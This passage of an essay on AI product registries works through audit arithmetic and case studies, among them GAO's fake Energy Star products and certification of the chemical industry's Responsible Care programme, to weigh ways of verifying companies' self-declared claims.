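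The book concludes that regulators need better detection or targeting, not more auditors. The formula doesn't quite support this, since *d* and *m* count equally in it. Perfect detection on eight controls would raise the 32% to 40%, while inspecting all 20 with the existing method would raise it to 80%. The advice is sound only where a better test costs less than more inspections, as it may with automated checks. The 69% also assumes that each audit is an independent chance to find the fault, but an auditor who repeats the same flawed test will miss the same fault every year.

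The Norwegian experiment also tested whether the threat of audits reduces violations. The agency wrote to a random group of importers announcing that it would audit far more often, but the letter made no difference to their violations. Telle links this to the agency's habit of answering a first violation with a warning. A warning keeps *L* close to zero, so a higher *a* changes very little.

Actual audits did change behaviour. Of the firms that the agency hadn't audited the year before, 41% had a violation, compared with 26% of those it had audited. Visits had a larger effect than self-audits. Audits may work partly by teaching firms what the rules require, and a voluntary registry could teach them that without the power to fine. *Hard versus Soft Intervention* (Lange, 2025) found a similar pattern with a mandatory payroll tax. In experiments with 1,974 random audits and 8,000 letters, audits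 immediately raised firms' payments, and letters had a weaker effect.

### What random audits can find

If 5% of listings are false and audits catch 60% of the false listings they examine, each random audit has a 3% chance of finding one. The chance that *n* audits find at least one is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or 78% for 50 audits and 95% for 100.

A registry can audit 50 entries, find nothing false, and still contain false listings. If one listing in 20 were false, 50 audits would find none of them about 8% of the time. The next table gives the largest share of false listings that is still plausible after a run of clean audits. If the share were any higher, the audits would have found at least one false listing more than 95% of the time.

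| Random audits, all clean | Largest plausible share of false listings if an audit detects 60% | Same, if an audit detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 100% |
| 50 | 10% | 29% |
| 150 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 2% | 5% |

These figures hardly depend on the number of entries in a large registry, so 150 audits are about as informative for 50,000 listings as for 5,000. The figures depend heavily on the detection rate, which registries seldom know. A registry can measure it by submitting claims that are known to be false and counting how many get through.

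### Energy Star's bogus products

GAO, the US congressional auditor, did this to Energy Star, a voluntary label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy run for energy-efficient products. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models, and for most kinds of product manufacturers reported their own figures.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites and rented mailboxes. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 imaginary products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and hadn't decided on three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. EPA officials said that probably nobody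 had read the clock's description, because its energy figures were plausible enough to pass the automated check.

*f* was between 75% and 90%, depending on what would have happened to the three undecided products. If 60% of real applicants had complied, a product with a label awarded this way would have had a 63% to 67% chance of being compliant. This estimate is only rough, because the investigators chose their products to probe for weaknesses and real false claims may look quite different.

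Only four of the 20 products needed any outside verification. Energy Star officials rejected a fan after learning from the testing body that it had never tested the product, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner also had to meet an outside safety standard, but officials accepted the fake company's word by email. Requiring an outside test gives little assurance if nobody confirms that the test took place. An AI registry could avoid this mistake by checking each certificate with its issuer.

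GAO didn't test the checks on products already in shops, but few such checks took place. EPA's *Integrity Report 2007* counts 172 models tested up to then. Officials also relied on manufacturers to report one another, which sometimes worked. For example, complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement over how LG tested its refrigerators. The officials also hoped a warning that false statements are a crime would deter cheats, but it cited the wrong part of the US Code and was missing from some forms.

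Energy Star has required outside certification and laboratory tests since 2011, and a share of the certified models is tested again each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports 74 disqualifications and a compliance rate of 94% among the 1,218 models that certification bodies tested in 2023.

Before the reform, EPA put compliance at 98% in a 2009 review, according to Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*. The earlier tests covered only high-volume products, so the fall to 94% doesn't mean that products got worse. Under the current rules in EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*, the agency may nominate up to half of the models for testing, and the certification bodies pick the rest at random. If EPA nominates the models it doubts, 94% understates compliance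 across all labelled products.

The failures were concentrated in lighting, which had 132 of the tests and 45 of the disqualifications, a failure rate of roughly a third. The rate for everything else was under 3%. These rates are approximate because some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year's tests. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* says the agency now watches brands more closely if their bulbs come from manufacturers with high failure rates.

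### Responsible Care before and after certification

Energy Star's laboratories measure the electricity a product uses, which is what buyers care about. The chemical industry also added outside certification to a voluntary programme, but its auditors examined less direct evidence.

The US chemical industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in the late 1980s after the Bhopal disaster. Its members had to follow codes on pollution and safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that before 2002, each member's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment of the company's progress, nobody outside certified it, and members faced no penalty for failing to follow the codes.

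The two researchers compared members' plants with similar plants of non-members between 1988 and 2001, and accounted for the possibility that companies with worse pollution problems were keener to join. In their final estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. In an earlier study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

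The programme may still have made plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. Companies may keep a promise without supervision when keeping it also protects them.

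From 2005 the association required all members to be certified by independent, accredited auditors and to complete an audit by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

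The most likely explanation is what the auditors were asked to examine. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), explains that the auditors certified a company's management system and set no limit on its emissions. Certification may therefore have lowered *f* for the claim "we have a system for managing pollution" but not for "we pollute less". The evidence is more favourable for ISO 14001, an environmental standard of the same type. Two of the most systematic studies reviewed in the draft found that certified facilities reduced emissions more than others.

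The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, whose emissions may also have fallen, so the industry's own figures don't show whether the program and its audits caused the decline.

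### Comparing registry designs

A hypothetical AI registry has 1,000 entries, 50 of them false, and can afford 50 audits a year. An audit of a false claim detects it 60% of the time. The registry could use the following designs alone or together.

| Design | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation with random audits | A fair estimate of how many entries are false | Each company is unlikely to face an audit |
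| Audits aimed at high-risk claims | More false claims found per audit | No check on everyone else |
| Separate labels for declared and verified fields | Buyers can see which claims someone has checked | Doesn't expose false claims |
| Expiry dates | Old claims drop off the list | A company can renew without looking again |
| Public challenge | Rivals and customers check at their own expense | Works only for claims that outsiders can test |
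| Whistleblower rewards | Exposes lies that only insiders know about | Needs money for rewards and protection for staff |

With random audits, the registry would find an average of 1.5 false entries a year. If it knew that 20 of the 50 false entries were among 100 high-risk ones, such as chatbots that give medical advice, it could audit only that group and find an average of six. A high-risk company with a false claim would then have a 30% chance of being caught, so a loss of about $167,000 would outweigh a $50,000 benefit. But the other 900 companies would learn that nobody was going to check them, and the registry could no longer estimate how many of its entries were false. Energy Star's mix of nominated and random tests is a sensible compromise. If the registry aimed half its audits at the high-risk group and chose the rest at random, it would find an average of nearly four false entries.

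Labelling each claim as verified or declared requires no auditors. A registry entry could include "base model: verified against supplier's bills, March 2026" and "tested for safety: declared by the company". The label wouldn't make the second claim more reliable, but a buyer wouldn't mistake it for a verified one, and a company could pay to verify only the claims its customers care about.

Expiry dates matter more for AI certifications than for refrigerator certifications, because AI products keep changing. Suppose a strict check makes 88% of entries true on the day of listing, and each year a tenth of the true ones become false as companies switch models or drop safeguards. After three years only 64% are still true, about the same as on the first day under the weak check. Yearly renewal with a new check would keep the share at 79% or above, but letting companies renew by ticking the same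 box again would achieve much less.

Public challenge worked against LG because a rival manufacturer can test a refrigerator in its own laboratory. A rival of the chatbot company could show that the chatbot gives wrong refund terms, but it couldn't show that the company trains on user data. Rivals also have an interest in making trouble, so a registry should ask challengers for evidence and publish the outcome of each case.

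Whistleblowers help most with claims about user data. If an insider had a 10% chance of reporting a false claim, on top of the 3% chance from audits, the combined chance of detection would be about 13%, and the loss needed to deter a lie worth $50,000 would fall from about $1.7 million to $394,000. Unlike the government under the False Claims Act, a voluntary registry recovers no money to share with whistleblowers, so it would have to pay them from its fees or from deposits that companies forfeit if they lie.

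### The price of more verification

The strongest objection to outside checks is their cost to small developers. Suppose each customer would pay $10,000 more for a chatbot that complies than for one that doesn't. If a strict check raises a customer's chance of getting a compliant chatbot from 65% to 88%, the customer should pay up to $8,800 extra instead of $6,500, so the check is worth about $2,300 per customer to an honest company. If the check costs $23,000, a company with ten customers breaks even and one with three loses about $16,000, while for one with 1,000 the fee is about 1% of the added revenue. The US Defense Department estimates that a small supplier's first outside assessment costs about $102,000, and a company would need about 45 customers to recover that.

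Some honest developers would therefore stay away, but the list could lose many of them and still be more reliable than under the weak check. If the fee drove off half of the 60 compliant applicants and none of the others, the strict check would leave 30 compliant companies and eight non-compliant ones, so a listed company would comply 79% of the time. The list would become as unreliable as under the weak check only if 45 of the 60 left. The honest companies that stayed away would lose business, and buyers would no longer find them on the list.

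A scheme can reduce this harm by introducing checks gradually. SOCMA, the trade association for makers of specialty chemicals, told the US Senate in 2005 that about 90% of its members were small businesses. Pharmaceutical Technology's *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program* reports that the association later replaced Responsible Care with its own programme, which had several tiers and outside verification. Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move* gives the timetable for the lower tiers: self-verification by the end of 2006, an outside review of the management system a year later, and an outside site visit by the end of 2008. An AI registry could give a start-up the same three years, as long as the registry entry showed which stage the company had reached.

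Assessors are scarce, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that independent AI assurance firms face numerous barriers. The shortage is a good reason not to audit every entry, but it doesn't justify auditing none, because a registry can still audit a sample. If an audit takes three days, auditing all 1,000 entries every year would occupy about 14 people full time, while auditing 50 would take one person about eight months.

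Immature standards are harder to work around, because vague requirements lead auditors to fail honest companies. Suppose auditors checked all 1,000 entries, detected 60% of the 50 false ones, and wrongly failed 5% of the 950 true ones. They would fail 30 companies correctly and about 48 wrongly. A registry should begin with claims that have a clear answer, such as which base model the chatbot runs on or whether a certificate is genuine. It can leave "tested for safety" as a declared field until it defines the required tests and what counts as a pass.

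### The 2026 argument for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026) argues that AI needs independent certification despite these difficulties. It starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. A company that pays for safety teams and tests therefore can't charge more for them. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

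They think publishing more information wouldn't solve this. A company that documents its system's weaknesses helps regulators, rivals and people who want to sue it, and it can avoid this by saying little. They propose tiered certificates, like those for green buildings. The lowest tier would use evidence that many responsible companies already produce. Higher tiers would require evidence that the system does people some good. None of the ten existing schemes and tools they reviewed requires such evidence.

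The arithmetic supports their starting point. In the example above, an honest company under a weak check loses $3,500 per customer because buyers can't tell it from the others, and a strict check recovers $2,300 of that. Their answers to the objections are less consistently convincing.

They reply that certification is feasible because leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers need only standardise and verify. That is true of the largest companies, but a start-up with four employees may have none of these. A certifier who relies on existing records will catch companies with nothing to show, which lowers *f*, but may miss those that left out their worst results. The higher tiers would be even harder to certify, because showing that a chatbot has improved people's lives requires a comparison with people who didn't use it. Researchers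 with 15 years of data on Responsible Care couldn't detect a benefit from certification.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer those who would rather have laws by arguing that regulation sets a legal minimum but arrives slowly, and that certificates can inform buyers in the meantime. This works for honest companies but less well against dishonest ones, because before the law arrives, *L* may be little more than the loss of the certificate.

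The objection they consider most practical is that buyers may not care. They answer that certificates should count in procurement, investment and insurance, and point out that SOC 2 became almost compulsory once large customers asked for it. This would probably get companies to take part, but it would also raise *B*. If a certificate decides who wins a $500,000 contract, a false one is worth ten times as much as in the earlier example, and the expected penalty has to grow by the same factor. The allegations against Delve concern SOC 2, the scheme they hold up as a model.

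The paper sets five requirements for a certification scheme, including independent governance and comparable results, but none of them is a penalty for false claims. Buyers could add a penalty themselves. For example, a bank that buys the chatbot can copy the company's registry declarations into the contract, with a right to inspect the records and a refund if any declaration proves false.
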